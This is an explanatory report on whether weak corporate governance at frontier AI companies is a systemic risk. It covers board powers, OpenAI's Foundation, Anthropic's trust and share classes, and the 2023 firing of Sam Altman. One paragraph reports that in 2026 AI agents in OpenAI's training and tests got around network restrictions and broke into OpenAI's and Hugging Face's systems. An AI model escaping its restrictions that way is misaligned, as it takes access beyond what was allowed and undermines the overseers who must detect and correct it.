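# Whether Fragile Corporate Governance Is a Systemic Risk in Advanced AI Development

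## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Frontier AI companies are firms that train AI models among the most capable available at the time. There are only a few of them, and several have untested forms of corporate governance, the rules and bodies that determine who directs a company, who can remove its leaders and whose interests they must serve. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a breakdown in one company's governance would harm only that company or would be a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm well beyond it.

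Much of the argument goes back to November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and employees rebelled. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the directors who had sought his removal had resigned, according to an account from Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University. Some people see this as a near-disaster in which a handful of directors almost broke up one of the world's leading AI companies. Others think the system worked, since the people with the most at stake reversed a bad decision within a week.

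The question concerns about five companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Epoch's middle estimates for the end of 2025 add up to computing power equal to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, with OpenAI at 1.7 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. Computing power is concentrated in these companies, but Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used under half of the AI computing power then running in the world, with the rest serving cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world total. Epoch expects these two companies' share to grow. If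 they start at 20% and expand a third faster than the world does each year, their share will double in two and a half years.

### Boards, duties and control

A board of directors is legally in charge of a company. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. This law matters here because OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. *The Delaware Way*, an official explainer from the state, lists hiring and firing executives among a board's ordinary powers. OpenAI's board used this power in an unusual way when it dismissed Altman.

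Directors answer in turn to shareholders. Whoever holds a majority of the votes can normally remove any director at any time, without giving a reason. Much of the novelty in AI governance depends on an exception to this rule. A company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can remove them without cause. A founder, a charity or a trust can hold such shares and use them to choose directors whom ordinary investors cannot dismiss at will.

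A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe the company and its shareholders two such duties. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce both with restraint. Under the business judgement rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made in good faith and with due care, even if it turned out badly, and directors generally breach the duty of care only through gross negligence. The rule exists so that boards will take risks with shareholders' money. Shareholders accept this when they buy shares, but the public has not agreed to it, which is one reason to doubt that company law alone can manage risks that fall on the public.

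Directors of a nonprofit also have a duty of obedience, which binds them to the organisation's mission. A nonprofit board governed OpenAI in 2023, and Digital Planet reads the board's dismissal of Sam Altman as an apparent attempt to fulfil that duty.

A controlling shareholder can outvote all the others or has equivalent power. Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder can qualify in three ways: by holding a majority of the votes, by having the right to choose most of the board, or by holding at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have the same power in practice. None of these depends on having put in most of the money. Multi-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others, lets founders keep control while owning a minority of the company. Under Delaware law, controlling shareholders acting in that role can owe damages to the company or other shareholders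 for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain, but not for carelessness or poor judgement.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions also require directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This obligation is weaker than it sounds, because directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. They satisfy the balancing requirement if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth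 $100 billion, shareholders would therefore need a $2 billion stake to sue. Listing the company would lower that threshold to $2 million but wouldn't make the case easier to win.

No court had ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors until 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case, which concerned a financing that would raise investors' stake in a company from about 25% of its stock to nearly 85%. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for shareholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must, even in such a sale, keep balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public benefit. It dismissed the claims because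 the statute protected the committee that negotiated the deal. The plaintiffs had complained mainly about money, so nobody yet knows how a court would treat a board that neglected its public purpose.

The corporate form currently protects a board whether it puts safety ahead of profit or profit ahead of safety. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring stressed this, objecting that the company's decision-makers would no longer have a primary duty to advance the charitable mission above everything else, as Frazier reported in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025). Some companies try to close this gap with a mission guardian, which is a person or body that investors do not choose and that has the power to put the mission ahead of profit. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are the main examples.

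### What makes a risk systemic

Banking researchers have long used the phrase "systemic risk" without agreeing on one meaning. *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) identifies three in common use. The first is a shock so big that it hits the whole economy. The second is contagion in the strict sense, where bank A defaults on bank B, B's loss exceeds its capital, and B then defaults on bank C. The third is a common shock, where one event hits several institutions because they have similar exposures, and depositors who see one bank fail withdraw money from any bank that resembles it.

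Bank failures have caused other banks to fail less often than people feared. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The government protected every creditor, so congressional staff calculated what would have happened otherwise. They found that a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made 27 of those banks insolvent, while a loss of ten cents would have made none insolvent. Kaufman and Scott concluded that trouble spreads almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures. They wrote this five years before the crash of 2008, so their confidence in the resilience of banks deserves less weight. Their distinction is still useful between a bank that fails because another bank failed and one that fails because it has the same weakness.

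After that crash, the G20 governments asked for guidance on which institutions are systemically important. Three international financial bodies, the IMF, BIS and FSB, responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The guidance centres on negative externalities. Each firm manages its own risk and return, and has little reason to count the damage its failure would do to others. The guidance proposes three criteria: size, interconnectedness and substitutability, meaning whether anyone else could provide the same service if the firm failed. A single point of failure is the extreme case of a missing substitute. It is a person, body or company whose failure would make the whole arrangement fail because nothing else can do its job in time.

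A bank's collapse harms the public through the financial system, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm the public directly, even if every rival company is healthy. Adding more AI companies can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many must fail to cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies has a 2% chance per year of a grave governance failure, independently of the others. If a single failure is enough to harm everyone, the yearly chance of harm is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, and each additional company raises it. If harm comes only when all five fail together and leave no substitute, the chance is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion, and each additional company lowers it. But if the failures are not independent, and a common shock always takes down all five at once, the chance of losing them all rises to 2%.

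The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The classification therefore applies to the model, and would be the same whether the company behind it had a scrupulous board or hardly any functioning board.

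Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, explains how the Act's use of "systemic risk" differs from its use in finance. In finance, the term refers to failures that cascade through connected institutions. The Act also includes harm that arises as models interact with society at large. Carey regards the resulting category as more a stand-in for regulators' uncertainty than a usable threshold. In the dispute over governance, "systemic" describes how a failure inside a company affects outsiders, so the older financial questions about contagion, common exposure and substitutes are a better guide than the Act's definition.

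### Four ways governance can fail

A company can disintegrate, with its staff leaving together, investors withdrawing, and the people who understand its models and unfinished safety work moving to different employers. Some people think OpenAI came close to this disaster in November 2023.

Oversight can also fail while the overseers remain in place. Capture means that a board or trust comes to serve the people it ought to check, perhaps because they pay its members, choose them or control what they learn. Three of OpenAI's six directors before the crisis were paid executives, including Altman. The other two executives both ended up on Altman's side, although one, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had at first defended the dismissal. Digital Planet points out that the nonprofit sector treats a salary from the organisation one oversees as a conflict of interest. Capture can also happen slowly,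 as in amoral drift, where a company's public mission gives way to profit without any formal decision to abandon it.

A different danger is that one person makes a dangerous decision and nobody is in a position to stop it. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, warned that control of AI was becoming concentrated in a few individuals as well as a few companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. The definition also requires that those people be held accountable if they fail to act. Independent evaluators do not have control in this sense, because they can examine a frontier model and raise the alarm but cannot stop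 its release.

Finally, the overseers may act rashly. A board or trust with no money at stake could dismiss a good chief executive or block a sound product on thin evidence, and wreck the company it meant to protect. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) name this danger after the ice-cream maker whose independent board fell out with its corporate owner.

These four failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Strengthening the guardian helps prevent unchecked decisions, but it also gives rash overseers more power. An override, a rule that lets shareholders or founders remove or dissolve the guardian, can protect against rash overseers, but it also gives the people under supervision a way to control their supervisors. Any design meant to guard against all four failures therefore depends on a judgement about which is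 most likely and which does the most harm.

### When a failure counts as systemic

Taylor (2010), in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, defined systemic risk in finance as a large triggering event that spreads through the financial sector and severely damages the wider economy. A similar test for AI governance can require that a failure be reasonably likely, that its harm reach outsiders, and that correction come too late or in the wrong direction. The test adds the condition about correction because people who think the present arrangements are good enough base their argument on it.

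How probable a harm must be to count as "reasonably likely" depends on how severe it would be. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and on that view a 1% chance that is tolerable for the loss of a product line is alarming for a catastrophe. There is also little evidence on likelihood, because the unusual governance structures are new and have been through few crises.

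For an AI company, reach requires that outsiders be harmed by a dangerous model, by the loss of a service that nobody else can supply, or by damage to other companies that spreads to the public. Investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in one company without meeting this condition. The IMF, BIS and FSB apply a similar test in finance, where a fall in asset prices is a systemic event only if it disrupts a financial service and threatens the real economy.

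Correction can fail because it comes too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The incident shows that two months can pass between the first sign of trouble inside a leading company and anyone understanding it, although this was not a board failure and people did stop it. A board that depends on management for its information is unlikely to understand such a problem sooner.

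A quick correction can also be wrong. OpenAI's employees and investors acted fast in 2023, but their speed is no evidence of whether they repaired a mistake or removed a check. That depends on whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman.

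## Who holds power at the leading AI companies

At every leading AI company, the board can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The companies differ in who chooses the board, whether anyone can stop a model's release over the chief executive's objection, and who can remove the overseers. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body charged with protecting the company's mission that has power over board seats. Meta, SpaceX, Alphabet and Microsoft have no such body, and founders hold most of the votes at all of them except Microsoft.

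### OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that had governed OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new corporation and holds 26% of its stock. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, allowed the change on conditions set out in a memorandum of understanding. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the memorandum lets the Foundation appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors.

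If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it would have to work through those directors. It could press them to dismiss Altman and, if they refused, replace them with people who would. Investors have no comparable route, however much stock they own.

The Foundation controls OpenAI's board through a special share called Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake in the company. Bracy (2026) and co-author Orson Aguilar, writing for a coalition that campaigns on the restructuring, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to go public, and selling new stock would likewise reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company without weakening its control of the board.

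The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a financial interest in the company it supervises. Bracy mentions a possible valuation of $1 trillion, at which the stake would be worth $260 billion. The Foundation could do a great deal of charitable work with that money, so its directors have a good reason, besides the usual ones, to want the share price to rise.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Altman was a director of both when the restructuring took effect. This overlap weakens the Foundation as a second line of defence. If the company's directors were unwilling to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could replace them, but many of those same directors would be helping to make that decision. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which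 would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said of the directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Two Foundation directors have no vote on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as an observer. They can give the Foundation an independent view of what the company is doing, but they cannot outvote the other directors.

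The chief executive normally decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then judges whether the model is safe enough. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that judgement. The California memorandum explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes in safety procedures and to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

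This power is broad because the committee need not show that anyone broke a rule. But a release goes ahead unless the committee learns of a problem in time and chooses to act. Much of what it knows must come from the company, whose own engineers were slow to understand the 2026 break-ins.

The public does not know whether the committee has ever halted a release. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well such companies are governed because the law requires the companies to publish so little. If the committee privately persuaded executives to postpone a launch, outsiders would not know it had objected. Its power to halt releases is best regarded as untested until a case becomes known.

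According to Bracy, the Class N share gives the OpenAI Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that OpenAI's articles of incorporation don't define. Blocking a dangerous model presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether the phrase covers cutting the safety team's computing budget or giving AI agents access to more of the company's systems, though either could matter as much as releasing a model.

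The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders. Its directors choose their successors, and neither investors nor employees can vote them out. In 2023 the directors who opposed Altman left under pressure, although no outsider had a formal right to remove them. The rules could also change. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the structure who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement because it was struggling to list at a reasonable valuation.

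### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of common stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before the shares began trading, describes the arrangement as "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Two of the classes have only one share each, and the holders of those two shares decide who sits on the board. The term "general vote" below means the vote on matters put to shareholders as a whole.

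| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, divided equally among the shares | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
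| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares carry control of OpenAI but almost no voting power at Anthropic, despite the shared name. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google holds 13.4%, according to the final prospectus figures in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but neither can use that stock to elect a director. Both also have contracts with Anthropic, which can give a supplier influence that its shares do not.

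Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 with the right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to elect a majority since February 2026.

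The trust kept its four board seats after the listing, but control of the other three changed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes the arrangement a few weeks before the listing. Common shareholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats, and the founders' Class F share alone is a majority of that vote. The founders therefore gained control of the only seat that outside investors could fill.

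The trustees are a separate body from the board, and this is a real difference from OpenAI, where many of the same people serve on both sides. Anthropic designed the trust to insulate its members from any financial interest in the company. There are five positions, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees:

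- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

None of the trustees is known mainly for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may suit its main job of choosing directors, which requires judgement of people more than knowledge of machine learning. The trustees are less qualified to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous.

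The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, so the directors they elect would have to vote to remove him. With all seven board seats filled, removal would need four votes. The trust elects exactly four directors, so all of them would have to agree unless a director the trust did not elect joined them. The trustees cannot instruct the directors they elect, because those directors owe their legal duties to the company and must use their own judgement. The trustees can, however, replace a director in whom they lose confidence.

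Filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trust can fill only three on its own, one short of a majority.

Vacancies also affect who controls the board. Jay Kreps, a trust-elected director, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust still had not replaced him in early October. By leaving his seat empty for five months, the trust gave up the majority that is its main source of power, and each side had three directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could hardly have cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, but a motion to remove him would still have failed on a tie.

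The company's management also has some influence over who joins the board and the trust. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its usual rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the board's nominating committee, as Reuters reported in an article that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?*. A listed company would normally need independent directors on that committee. The trustees must also notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, which gives Amodei a chance to object but not a veto.

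### The founders' share

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how much new stock Anthropic issues. Amazon and Google have no general votes, and all the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9%, so outside investors cannot outvote the founders, even together, as long as the founders agree with one another.

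The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own Class A stock. A rough estimate from Lichtenberg's figures is that they have about 57% when they vote together. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. Subtracting the Class N stock held by the fund, Amazon and Google leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 240 million shares each, or 1.7 billion together, which is roughly 15% of Class A and adds about seven percentage points to their share of the general vote.

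Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This will do little to reduce their control of the company, since they can keep their say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their stock. They may also keep the votes on shares they give to charity. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

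The founders' Class F shares carry 50.1% of the vote, but a majority of the founders must agree on how to use it. If they cannot, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal and 40% opposed it, the Class F votes would divide the same way and the proposal would pass by 60 to 40. A deadlock among the founders would therefore let Class A holders decide, so investors who want more influence have a reason to welcome disagreement among the founders.

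The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While all seven founders remain, directing the share takes four of them. If four leave, the share still exists and two of the remaining three are a majority, so two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

When the share lapses, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now control, but they will not be able to replace them all at once. Reuters reported that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. This arrangement slows hostile takeovers, but it would equally slow shareholders who wanted to correct a mistake. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have gone, because the trust's share has no expiry date. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to another holder.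 Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, even if that holder had no commitment to the company's mission.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and a majority of the existing trustees appoints new ones. Shareholders and founders do not elect trustees, but the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might preserve the mission by entrusting it to people who share it, or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

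Accounts written before the listing are no longer reliable on whether investors can override Anthropic's trust. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, as a safeguard against rash trustees. In October, loops found no such override in the company's charter. The charter did allow the trust's special stock to be converted to ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. Any power to dissolve the trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

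Anthropic published the trust agreement with its listing documents later that month. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. The employees have their own class of stock, Class E, for votes on a few specified matters. On this reading, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to the founders and employees. Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure would require substantial agreement among several parties.

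Mowshowitz's summary does not specify the threshold for the employees' vote, and the strength of the trust depends on it. If a bare majority is enough, the founders need to persuade just over half of a workforce that they hire, pay and lead. If the threshold is much higher, a minority of staff could save the trust. The founders cannot act alone in either case, which is the trustees' main protection. That protection would be weak if employees rallied to their chief executive in a crisis, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

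Another danger, besides removal of the trust, is that its terms will be ignored. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can go to court to enforce the trust agreement. Outside shareholders can do so only if they have held 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit.

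Very few investors could meet this condition. With an estimated 11 billion Class A shares, 10% is about 1.1 billion shares, worth around $90 billion at the $83 offer price. Amazon and Google own more of the company than that, but their Class N stock does not count because it does not vote. By comparison, a shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue a listed public benefit corporation over how its directors balance their duties. In practice, only the trustees, and the company and founders they are supposed to check, can enforce the trust.

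### Who decides on Anthropic's releases

The trust has influence over board seats but not over ordinary decisions about models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's October filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both descriptions are partly true, because the trust has no general veto but does have a say in one important kind of case.

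Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Depending on the findings, the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan to develop or deploy the model can go ahead. The board's safety and risk committee helps to oversee model safety, but Sharma does not describe it as having the power to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has. In October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

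The exception concerns the argument that releasing a risky model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same risks. AI companies have strong reasons to make this argument. If an Anthropic risk report relies heavily on this reasoning, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. The rule is well aimed because it brings in outsiders where competition is most likely to distort insiders' judgement.

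But somebody has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on the argument, and the executives who want the release are in the best position to describe their own reasoning. Sharma asks who would ensure that the company obtained the required approvals before going ahead, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. Frazier could not recall seeing any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If the board knew there was something to stop, it could still order a halt under its general authority over the company, or dismiss a chief executive who refused.

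A power to delay a launch also depends on whether the company can afford to wait. Sharma recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day pause before approving a launch. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments for the year after September 2026 at about $70.7 billion, or roughly $17 billion for 90 days if they fall evenly. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. It could therefore pay its bills during a pause, so executives could not easily claim that a three-month delay would bankrupt it. They would still face unhappy customers and might lose ground to competitors.

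The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, because it can replace OpenAI's whole board and its committee can halt any release. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, because they do not sit on the company's board and have no financial stake in its next launch. Whether either body works in practice is disputed.

### Companies without a mission guardian

The other companies have more familiar structures. Founders of technology companies often keep control through multi-class stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single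 class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns give shareholders a reason to accept founder control, but they are not evidence about the risks to anyone else.

Meta is the clearest case of control by one person. Mark Zuckerberg is its founder, chairman and chief executive, and in 2025 he held about 61% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The board has the legal power to dismiss him, but his votes let him replace the directors. Management, which he leads, decides on model releases, and anyone inside the company who opposes him risks losing their position.

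Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is similar. He founded the company, runs it and has long held most of its votes. Since xAI became part of SpaceX, the board and shareholders of a rocket and satellite company have also been responsible for a frontier AI developer. They cannot remove Musk while he keeps his majority, and no separate body can halt a release by SpaceXAI.

Control is less concentrated at Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes, but neither has a majority alone. The board can dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answers to Alphabet's management and can also lose his job. Page and Brin are outside the company's daily management and could in principle correct it, but nothing obliges them to do so for the public's sake, since Alphabet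 is an ordinary corporation.

Microsoft builds its own models and is a major shareholder in OpenAI. It has one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, so its investors can replace directors at annual elections, and the directors can replace the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Of these companies, Microsoft comes closest to the textbook model of accountability, though that accountability is to shareholders. OpenAI departs far from this model because the Foundation's special share lets it appoint the directors, even though Microsoft held a slightly larger stake, about 27%, after the 2025 restructuring.

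The table gives the formal position at each company as of early December 2026. "Overseers" means the guardian if the company has one, and otherwise the board.

| Company | Who can remove the chief executive? | Who can stop a model's release? | Who can remove the overseers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose directors the Foundation appoints and removes | The chief executive decides, but the Foundation's safety committee can order a halt | The Foundation's directors choose their own successors; investors have no vote |
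| Anthropic | The board, with four directors elected by the trust and three by a general vote that the founders control | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and the trust must both approve in some cases | Trustees choose trustees; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Management, under Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
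| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | The board, but Musk can outvote other shareholders | Management, under Musk | Musk |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | The board | Management, under the board | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Microsoft | The board | Management, under the board | A majority of shareholders' votes |

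## The firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. For more than two years, the public knew the story mainly through leaks and short company statements. Then a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 produced sworn testimony, private text messages and internal memos. The plaintiff was Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started the rival company xAI. He accused OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity's mission. His lawyers called several of Altman's critics, so jurors heard evidence selected to damage Altman. Messages from 2023 are harder to discount because they predate Musk's lawsuit.

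### OpenAI's structure at the time

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both. Investors in the subsidiary could earn returns up to a cap, but MacLellan (2023) pointed out during the crisis, in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, that they had no power at board level. Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a board seat.

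Three of the board's six members were OpenAI executives: Altman, Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, according to the company's announcement of Altman's departure (2023). In a vote of the full board, a majority was four, so the three outsiders needed at least one executive's vote to remove Altman.

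McCauley testified that she joined in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist investor pressure. But the structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial. The directors had other jobs and relied on Altman and his staff for most of what they knew.

### How the complaints reached the board

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had criticised Altman's management in a document dated September 2022, more than a year before he was fired. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was generating "chaos and churn", and she apparently gave the document to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document and reports that Murati later gave Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and other material.

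At the request of other directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page report on Altman's leadership. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Piedmont Exedra reported that the directors relied partly on this document when they voted. Toner testified that Sutskever approaching the board had been a starting point for the decision (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

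The first warnings came from two of Altman's most senior colleagues, and the independent directors acted on them. Within days of the firing, both colleagues were asking for his return.

### Five days in November

On Thursday, 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They dismissed him on a video call. Brockman, who chaired the board, was not on the call, according to several reports that MacLellan cites.

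The public announcement on Friday afternoon attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process" in which the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications", which hindered the board's ability to do its job. It gave no examples. It predicted a seamless transition and said that Brockman would give up the chairmanship but stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left that evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

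Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning either. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he told the jury a director should have contacted him, as head of OpenAI's largest investor. When he asked board members for specifics, he said, he got no clear answers. "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he testified.

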